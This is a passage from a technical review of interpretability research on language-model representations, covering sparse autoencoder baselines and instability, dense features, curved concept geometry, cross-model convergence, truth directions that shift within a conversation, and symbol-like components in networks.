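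| Measure | Fully trained | Random dictionary | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, 160 active features | 85% | 58% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept, 225 active | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing one fact without changing others, 160 or more active | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (at 160) |

The autoencoders are JumpReLU in the first row and BatchTopK in the others. The first row gives a baseline for claims about sparsity, since 160 random directions out of 73,728 can account for 58% of the variance. Only the improvement from 58% to 85% shows that the learned directions fit the model better than random ones. The second row shows that finding one feature that matches a concept is weak evidence, because some of 73,728 random directions will match it by chance.

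Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but that conclusion depends mainly on a third baseline, which explained 79% of the variance and edited facts as well as a trained autoencoder. Its dictionary vectors could change during training, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Within that limit, a vector can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value, far more than two random vectors typically have. This baseline could therefore learn a great deal, so it is not really random.

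The same researchers tested autoencoders on artificial activations built as sparse sums of features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and contained on average 20 of 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types recovered almost none despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, mostly the most common features. The test is severe because typical interference between random directions is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. It still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, even when every feature is linear and sparse.

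### Dictionaries that change between runs

If a model has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find it. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the 32,768 features of one with those of the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

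Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and found that two runs shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one still appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

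Absorption is probably not the main reason separate runs differ, because longer training worsens absorption but makes the runs more similar. The type of autoencoder matters more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, as well as autoencoders of other types, and checked how often each feature reappeared in other runs.

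| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at most 5% of other runs | In at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (λ‖z‖₁ penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing the unstable ones barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Unstable features also responded more often to word fragments and punctuation.

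When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Stability is therefore good evidence that autoencoders find something the model learned. It is weaker evidence that the model's representations are sparse, because principal components are also the same in every run and they describe activations densely.

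### Features that are active on much of the text

A sparse autoencoder's training objective discourages features that are active all the time, but autoencoders sometimes learn them anyway. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether the autoencoder's training had created these features by accident, they deleted the subspace the features spanned from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Deleting the subspace of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect, so the density comes from the model's activations.

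Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. An autoencoder's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs two features to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. A model would always need some of these quantities, such as how far the current token is from the start of the sentence. Others affect how confident the model is in its prediction or raise the scores of all words that start with a certain letter.

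One group of pairs is also a problem for the linear view. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track which of two topics a passage is currently about, and the topics differ from passage to passage. Sun and colleagues steered along these pairs and asked a language model to match the resulting text to one of the two features. The model could usually do this when it saw examples from the same passage, judging only 2–5% of cases unclear, but it judged 53–80% unclear when the examples came from other passages. If the meaning of a direction depends on the passage, a single label cannot describe it.

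Dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens, are a small minority of the dictionary but a larger share of the features active on each token. At layer 25, 0.4% of features lie partly in a subspace that hardly affects word scores directly. Three-quarters of these are dense, and those account for 40% of all dense features. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, this would mean about 120 dense features, which together would supply at least 12 active features per token on average.

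### The part autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders also leave part of every activation unexplained, up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the remainder consists of rare features missing from the dictionary, wider dictionaries should eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by trying to predict the error vector,

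e = h − (the autoencoder's reconstruction of h)

with a linear map from h. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction v, and v is perpendicular to the other features, the linear map h → (v·h)v recovers the missing piece exactly. So error that consists of missing linear features should be predictable in this way.

The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. At a fixed number of active features in the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries got wider, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same. A second autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part did worse than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. Engels and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable part probably does not consist of linear features that the autoencoder has yet to learn.

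Restoring this part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it is not irrelevant noise. Choosing the active features with a slower, more powerful algorithm barely reduced it. Allowing more active features did reduce it, which suggests that some of it arises because the autoencoder has to describe activations more sparsely than they really are.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

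Bhalla and colleagues offer a different explanation for many of these failures. They think activations are sparse sums of curves and surfaces, and that autoencoders break these shapes into pieces because each feature has only one direction. Their own experiments used days of the week, but the months work the same way. Put January at 0° on a circle and February at 30°, so that February is cos 30° · u + sin 30° · v, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one. An autoencoder can represent this circle in three ways:

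- Capture: a small fixed group of vectors spans the plane of the circle. Two vectors are enough in principle. Since strengths cannot be negative, the autoencoder could use u, −u, v and −v, and February would have strengths of 0.87 on u and 0.5 on v.
- Tiling: each vector covers one stretch of the circle. For example, one feature might be strongest on February and weaker on January and March.
- Dilution: many overlapping vectors share the work. A text about February might activate a winter feature, a feature for the first quarter and several others, and no small group of them describes the whole circle.

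The sparsity penalty favours tiling over capture. Capture describes February with two active features whose strengths total 1.37, while tiling needs only one feature of strength 1, pointing directly at February. The penalty therefore pushes an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary towards twelve month features. Each would look sparse and specific, even if the model itself stores the month as a continuous position on a circle.

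Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, good reconstruction implies capture. For a circle, the dictionary must contain two vectors that span its plane, the cosine between any two dictionary vectors must be below 1/3, and an idealised algorithm must choose the strengths. A dictionary with one vector per month breaks the second condition, because the vectors for neighbouring months are 30° apart and have a cosine of 0.87.

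They then built an artificial test with known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding one point from each of four shapes. TopK autoencoders with 512 dictionary vectors represented these sums using between 3 and 25 active vectors. Capture was best with about four active vectors. With more, redundant vectors became active, causing dilution.

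The best number is surprisingly low. A circle needs two vectors and a torus four, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active vectors. An autoencoder with only four active vectors can give each shape just one on average. A different measure tested whether the 48 shapes could be identified from statistics on which vectors are active together, and the result was clearest with about 8 to 16 active vectors. The test therefore supports the claim that the sparsity setting determines how an autoencoder represents a shape, but it does not show that the best setting equals the number of shapes present.

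In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, none of five types of autoencoder achieved compact capture, because they all needed many more features to describe a concept well than the concept's curve has dimensions. When the concept was the year, some features were active for years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Different autoencoders had quite different features, but on inputs about a single concept, they arranged that concept's values in much the same way.

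The pieces can sometimes be put back together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features using a statistical model of which ones are active together and which exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a curve that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping features by the angles between their vectors, as in the original search for circles, worked much less well.

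*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, changes the autoencoder itself. It divides the dictionary into small blocks of vectors and limits how many blocks are active, but not how many vectors are active within a block. A whole circle can then fit in one block and count only once toward the limit. On artificial sums of curves, these autoencoders recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The artificial data matched the method's assumptions, and the tests on real networks used vision models, so how much this helps with language is not yet known. The method still assumes that few concepts are active at once.

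### Which failures curvature explains

Curvature explains some of the differences between runs. If several dictionary vectors share a plane, they can be arranged in many equally good ways, and each run can produce a different arrangement. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, and the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run also lay in roughly the same subspace as those of other runs. But that subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so the overlap is much weaker evidence than finding the same plane twice would be.

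Tiling could also explain feature splitting, since a wider dictionary can cover a curve with finer pieces. It would also explain why individual features are often poor probes, because each covers only part of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) for the limited value of autoencoders in probing, and think curved representations partly explain it. A linear probe doesn't face this difficulty because it can use the whole activation.

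Steering with a single feature may have unpredictable effects for two reasons. The first is that moving along one piece of a curve can push an activation off the curve. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe the second in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the scores for the next token changed. Few features had a consistent effect in one direction. The effects varied most for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. We would expect this even if such a feature were perfectly straight, because the word it helps to produce is different each time.

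Several other failures have nothing to do with curved features. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues contained only straight features, and most autoencoders still missed more than 90% of those features when some were rare. Absorption occurs with two straight features such as "lion" and "starts with L". Curvature also doesn't explain why features of random networks get good explanation scores, or why a feature that tracks position in a sentence is active so often.

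The unexplained error is harder to judge. Tiling a circle with twelve vectors, one active at a time, leaves an error of up to sin 15°, or 26% of the circle's radius. With 24 vectors, the maximum error falls to 13%. So if tiling caused most of the unpredictable error, wider dictionaries should reduce it, but in the middle layers they did not. Tiling could still be the main cause if the extra vectors represent new concepts instead of finer tiles.

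### Evidence that does not depend on autoencoders

Some sparsity follows from the text alone. Arabic was rare in Bricken and colleagues' training text, so any feature that accurately tracks Arabic script must be off almost all the time. The same is true of features for DNA sequences and for most people's names. But we can't tell from word counts how many features are active on a typical token, or whether the rest of the activation is sparse too.

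Engels and colleagues applied one test directly to raw activations. They found that a linear probe can predict the squared length of an activation almost perfectly. To see why this is informative, suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular features with strengths xᵢ, so that

‖h‖² = Σ xᵢ²

A linear probe can read each xᵢ but has to approximate xᵢ² with a straight line. If a feature is either absent (0) or present at a fixed strength c, then xᵢ² = cxᵢ and the prediction is exact. If its strengths are spread symmetrically around zero, as in Gaussian noise, the best-fitting line is flat and predicts only the average of xᵢ². The result therefore counts against the idea that activations resemble noise centred on zero, and Engels and colleagues consider it reassuring for the linear view.

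But a feature can pass this test without being sparse. If its strength is spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is never zero, yet a straight line still predicts 99% of the variance in the strength's square. A few large features that are always on could produce the same result, so the test is better evidence that strengths are one-sided than that they are often zero.

A more specific test would find a direction from labelled examples, such as the difference between the model's average activations on French and English text, then plot activations along that direction for a large sample of ordinary text. A sparse feature should produce a narrow peak from the many tokens where it is absent and a separate tail from the few where it is present, while a dense feature would produce one broad hump. Interference from other features widens the peak, so the test works best for strong features. It also tests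 only one feature at a time.

One way to test whole activations is to compare them with noise that has the same mean and variance and see which a dictionary can describe more sparsely at equal accuracy. This still uses an autoencoder, but the autoencoder's preference for sparse descriptions affects the activations and the noise equally. Heap and colleagues tried this on GloVe word vectors and found that the real vectors could be described more sparsely than the noise, but the gap was smaller than for artificial data built from sparse features. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a small random network made them look sparser. A comparison on the residual stream of a large model would therefore need matched noise as one control, to show that the activations are sparse at all, and the same model with random weights as a second, to show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

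## Whether different models converge on the same representations

Two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different dictionaries, but two models could still represent the same concepts in the same way. Researchers use "converge" in at least four senses, and models can converge in one sense but not another. Representations may become more alike, or more linear, as models get larger. They may settle into a stable form during training. Networks with different designs, or separate training runs of one design, may arrive at the same structure. And a model's representations may shift towards a new arrangement within a single conversation.

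### As models get larger

Early evidence came from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looked for truth directions in three sizes of LLaMA-2. They gave each model simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but true statements with "larger" fell on the same side as false ones with "smaller". In the 70B model, one direction separated true from false for both "larger" and "smaller" statements.

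The 13B model's activations were already linear. In larger models, the most prominent property they represented was more general, which can look like a truth direction emerging with size. Marks and Tegmark suggest that mid-sized models may have a prominent feature that correlates with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in another. For example, the close association between "Beijing" and "China" goes with truth in the statement that Beijing is in China, and with falsehood in the statement that it is not.

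Their editing experiments also complicate the trend. They shifted activations along a truth direction and measured how far the model then treated false statements as true, on a scale where 1 means as confidently as it treats true ones. A direction found by logistic regression on statements about cities scored 0.13 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.77 in the 13B model and 0.58 in the 70B model. The 13B model therefore had a usable direction that logistic regression mostly missed.

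Some features seem to appear only once models reach a minimum size, and then stop improving as models grow. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether a linear probe can predict, just before a model completes a sentence like "The director of the movie Inception is", whether the model will recall the fact. The paper counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. The last column below gives the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random known fact above a random forgotten one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

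| Pythia model | Accuracy of always guessing "forgotten" | Probe accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 82% | 82% | 0.55 |
| 1.4B | 80% | 83% | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 75% | 83% | 0.86 |
| 12B | 67% | 79% | 0.85 |

The probe's advantage over guessing grows with every step in model size, but only because larger models forget fewer facts, which makes guessing less accurate. The probe's AUC barely changes above 1.4 billion parameters. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar threshold in Pythia models probed for associations set up in the prompt. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 65% and 71% in models with at least a billion.

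A newer and larger study found steady improvement instead. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples per task. Their truth task used pairs like "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". In the Qwen2.5 family, the error (1 − AUC) of a probe that reads every layer fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the power law

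E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At this rate, halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large. A linear probe on a single layer followed a law of the same form. So did the other families, although doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3.

How the two studies labelled facts may explain why only one found a plateau. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled each fact by whether the particular model could recall it, while Wu and Wei used the same true and false statements for every model. A small model that has never learned which service Bruce Darnell joined cannot represent the answer, linearly or otherwise, so part of the fall in error must come from larger models having learned more of the facts. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. The probe got halfway from chance to its best score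 with 240 examples in the 72B model and 8,200 in the 0.5B model. This suggests that the feature stands out more clearly from other variation in larger models, which could happen without its representation becoming more linear.

Isolating linearity requires an independent measure of what each model can distinguish. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, came close to providing one with 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers, and used this direction as a probe on 67 other sets of sentence pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They compared how often the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher with how often the model gave it a higher probability.

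In small models, the probe did up to 13.4 percentage points worse than the probabilities. In large ones, it did up to 6.9 points better, and the difference had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size. Small models therefore distinguish many sentences in their predictions without representing that information along one direction. This is better evidence for a trend towards linearity than falling probe error is, though the probe used only the last layer, and a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are.

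The direction also became more general in larger models. Probes did best on the kind of grammatical error they had been fitted on, and this advantage was strongest in the small and mid-sized models. Together with the findings on truth directions, this suggests that larger models have directions that apply to a wider range of inputs. It is much less clear that a larger share of their features is linear. A direct test would measure whether the gap between linear and non-linear probes closes as model size increases.

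Model size also has a mixed effect on sparsity, meaning here that few neurons represent a feature, not that few features are active on a token. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited linear probes to a few neurons and measured how well the probes detected more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. On average, representations became sparser with size, including those of programming languages and facts about people. Representations of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some simple features of the text's appearance were sparsest in the smallest models.

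Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes work against each other. Larger models have room to give rarer features their own neurons, but they can also split a general feature into specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

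### During training

Tamoyan and colleagues followed one Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters, through training. Their probe for known facts started at chance accuracy, improved early and soon levelled off. Features for numbers also develop gradually. But in the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on true and false statements, a truth direction appeared only long after the models had memorised the facts.

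Accuracy curves like these show when a linear probe can first detect a property, but not when the property's direction stops changing. Researchers would have to fit a probe at one stage of training and test it at another to find that out.

### One pattern in every network, but not one geometry

Comparing networks with different designs is a harder test of convergence than comparing copies of one model. For example, the transfer of a misalignment direction between fine-tuned versions of Qwen is weaker evidence because those versions started from the same weights.

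In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how very different networks represent numbers. They applied a Fourier transform to the vectors that each network's input table assigns to the numbers 0 to 999, looking for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Every pretrained model they examined had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and GloVe word vectors. The same periods appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. One likely reason is that people write round numbers like 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours.

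A pattern with a period of 10 seems to imply that a network represents the last digit. To check, the researchers trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens and fitted a linear probe for the last digit. They scored it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the number of possible answers, here 10, so chance scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. A transformer scored 85, or about 87% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates its memory linearly, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance, although its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

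A theorem in the paper explains how this is possible. Put the numbers into ten groups by last digit. The total strength of the patterns that repeat every ten numbers depends only on how far apart the groups' average vectors are. It does not depend on how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their average. Suppose each number n gets a single coordinate:

e(n) = (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

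If B is 0.001, the numbers 7, 17, 27, ..., 997 all lie between 7 and 7.1, and the ten last-digit groups form separate clumps. If B is 10, the formula gives n itself, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one for each answer, so it would classify at most 10.9% of these numbers correctly. Yet the group averages are as far apart as before, so the pattern is equally strong. Fu and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every period and any strength of pattern.

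According to the other half of the theorem, no linear probe can beat chance without the pattern. This claim is slightly too strong. The groups {−1, −1, 2} and {1, 1, −2} have the same average, but a threshold at zero sorts four of the six points correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the probe the researchers used.

In the LSTM, large differences among the representations of numbers with the same last digit hid the pattern. Along the direction that best separated the last-digit groups, the ratio of between-group to within-group variation was about a hundredth of the transformer's. With residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, its score rose from chance to 39.

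### Which training choices mattered

Fu and colleagues also removed particular kinds of information from the training text and trained a new transformer on each altered version. The periodic patterns still appeared in every model, but the probe no longer scored well on all of them.

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
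| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can influence one another | 53.0 |
| Numbers cannot influence one another | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The last row shows that word frequencies alone can produce the pattern, but not a usable representation of the last digit. For that, the network needs information about which words and numbers occur near each number, and several sources contribute this information. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' theory that co-occurrence shapes the circle of months. The results also show that networks differ in how much of this information they extract. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored only 29.3.

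The algorithm that adjusts the weights mattered too, but neither of the two they tested was always better.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near chance |

The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with scores of about 70 to 80, and the gap is still very large.

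Agreement was much closer among eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. All eight scored at least 98 on whether a number is even, its remainder after division by 5 and its last digit. They differed on properties that decimal notation does not make obvious. On the remainder after division by 7, DeepSeek-V3, the largest, scored 84, while the other seven were near chance.

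In models trained only on addition, the learned features depended heavily on the form of the task. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into blocks of three, so the model had to add each pair of blocks and keep the remainder after division by 1,000. Scores for the last digit were then near perfect with both training algorithms. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the patterns varied from run to run and the scores stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run suddenly learned to solve new sums and the other never did. Training on numbers written in base 15 produced features for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

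These networks therefore agree because they share a number system, a tokenizer and similar text. Their agreement is also not evidence for single directions over curves. If the ten digits lie around a circle, a straight line can separate each one from the rest, so a linear probe would succeed on the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. If so, an image model's representation of a photograph would be similar to a language model's representation of its caption.

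Different models' vectors have different lengths and unrelated axes, so researchers compare the relations between inputs in each model. One method finds each input's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many they share. Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' full tables of similarities between inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the evidence for convergence depended on the choice of method from the start. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models were more alike when they counted shared neighbours, but the trend was very weak when they used CKA.

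*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can raise similarity scores by itself. Wider models tend to get higher scores, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers that might match. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each real score with scores from shuffled inputs, where any similarity is due to chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same inputs near each other, even when a language model was compared with an image model, but the distances between those inputs no longer matched.

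Words can have the same nearest neighbours in two models even when the distances between them differ. Suppose one model places "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 3 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, although "car" is far more isolated in the second. Gröger and colleagues propose that models converge only on these local relationships. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare, so scale may not fully explain why their results differ.

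Yao and colleagues argue that this hypothesis, like the linear one, depends on which differences count. A measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation will usually rate any two models as identical if they have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. Models with different widths and tokenizers will almost never count as the same if the measure requires all distances to match.

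*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may come to share statistics about what they observe, but argues on philosophical grounds that this does not justify concluding that they are approaching a single underlying reality. The number patterns support this caution, because they appeared in every network and also in a list of word frequencies, which represents nothing about arithmetic.

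The surviving result, that models share nearest neighbours, has limited value for the debate about directions. June's neighbours could be May and July in two models even if one stores the months on a circle and the other on an irregular loop. We would expect shared neighbours if models learn similar curves from similar text, but they would also appear if each model used a different set of linear features.

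### Within one conversation

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations for the same word can change a great deal. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They gave it puzzles about stacking blocks, with the names of the actions replaced by unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack" in one version and a different word in another. As the model reasoned, its activations for different words with the same role grew more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted vectors from late in the reasoning into its early stages, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The original model, not yet trained to reason, showed nearly the same convergence when it read the same text.

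Here the change helps, because "attack" has a new meaning in the puzzle. The same flexibility causes trouble for a direction that is supposed to have one meaning everywhere. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either the right or the wrong answer, and fitted a linear probe to the activation at the answer. If φ is the probe's score, their measure adds up

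φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)

over a set of questions. A positive total means that right answers lie further along the direction.

The total became negative after a user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed. The probe may have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally also the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to identify true answers in both situations.

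This more robust direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's turns contained increasingly extravagant claims about the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, wrong answers to questions about chakras lay further along the direction than right ones, while answers to basic science questions kept their usual order. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. It got 78% of the chakra questions right without the conversation and none after it, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect.

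The researchers presented the replies in both conversations as Gemma's own, although it had not written them. The result was much the same when Gemma did write the replies. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the representation switched back and forth depending on which side was being played. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, which would fit all of these results.

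A defender of fixed directions could accept this explanation and rename the feature, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced "black" with "mine" in Othello. The direction might represent what the current character sincerely believes. An assistant playing along with opposite day still thinks the Earth is smaller than the sun, while a believer in chakras disagrees with the assistant about chakras but not about sound. The new label would explain more than the old one only if it predicted results in new conversations. If the new label is correct, the direction would be much less useful for detecting falsehoods, since a character can be sincerely wrong.

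Renaming helps less with the steering results. The researchers steered with a different direction, fitted to activations just before the answer. Pushing activations along it normally made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras, though it had its usual effect after the conversation about consciousness. A vector whose effect reverses with context lacks the fixed meaning that Elhage and colleagues' account requires.

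The evidence covers only a few conversations and comes mostly from one model. It does not show that Gemma uses the factuality direction to choose its answers. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the questions about consciousness too unreliably for a longer test. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version, perhaps because small models make less use of the preceding text. If this pattern holds more widely, conversations may most easily reverse a truth probe in the models where it works best on isolated statements.

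## Whether linear and sparse representations are near-discrete

A feature that is usually off and occasionally on is much like a symbol, such as a grammatical tag that a word either has or lacks. Scholars have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about whether symbolic or continuous representations describe language better. Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that language needs both, and that language models have learned to use symbol-like representations alongside continuous ones.

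Her argument starts from the non-linear functions inside networks, such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising x from 5 to 6 only raises it from 0.993 to 0.998. A network can therefore get graded behaviour from inputs near zero and almost switch-like behaviour from large ones. Current feed-forward blocks rarely use the sigmoid, but attention works in a similar way. If a head divides its attention between two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, the softmax gives the first a weight of σ(s₁ − s₂).

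### Parts of a network that act like symbols

Boleda calls processing near-discrete if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information, in a way that people can interpret. Some of the simplest examples come from an older translation network that Bau and colleagues studied in 2019. Changing one neuron's value for the word "supported" changed the French translation from the past tense ("a appuyé") to the present ("appuie"). In another sentence, changing one neuron's value turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from feminine ("las partes interesadas") to masculine ("los partidos interesados"). The masculine version is a possible translation only if the parties are political.

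Some attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, one head connects a possessive such as "its" to the noun it belongs to, even when five tokens separate them. Other heads spread their attention over most of the sentence, with no clear pattern.

Boleda's most detailed example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, meaning a group of components that work together. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to stop a third group from attending to "John", and that third group copies the remaining name to the output. A short computer program could carry out the same procedure. Researchers later found the circuit in a larger GPT-2 model, which also used parts of it to name an object's colour.

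Boleda concedes that when researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over, and that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several unrelated functions. She also concedes that the translation network spread gender and number over more neurons than tense, and that word meaning is much less symbol-like than grammar, since no firm rule determines when to use "fast" and when to use "swift". She still finds the specialised heads significant, because a model could spread everything over many components but does not. In a 2026 talk, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language?*, she presented the idea more cautiously, as a possibility that depends on how models use their flexibility.

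### Four meanings of "discrete"

Boleda's definition, which she admits is fuzzy, is about which part of a network is responsible for something. A component can satisfy it without behaving like a symbol. For example, one neuron could store how polite a sentence should be on a continuous scale, and changing its value would make the output more or less polite. The neuron would have a single, interpretable function, but its value would be graded.

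The tense neuron could be graded too. The network has to write either "a appuyé" or "appuie", so even if the neuron's value changed gradually, the translation would switch suddenly at the point where one form became more probable than the other. It helps to separate four questions:

- Selection: is there a definite set of features that are on, while all others are off?
- Strength: does a feature have only two values, or does it come in degrees?
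- Localisation: is a small part of the network responsible for the feature?
- Stability: does the model ignore small changes to an activation?

The evidence for localisation is good for parts of grammar, as Boleda's examples show. Sparsity bears most directly on selection.

### What sparsity does and does not make discrete

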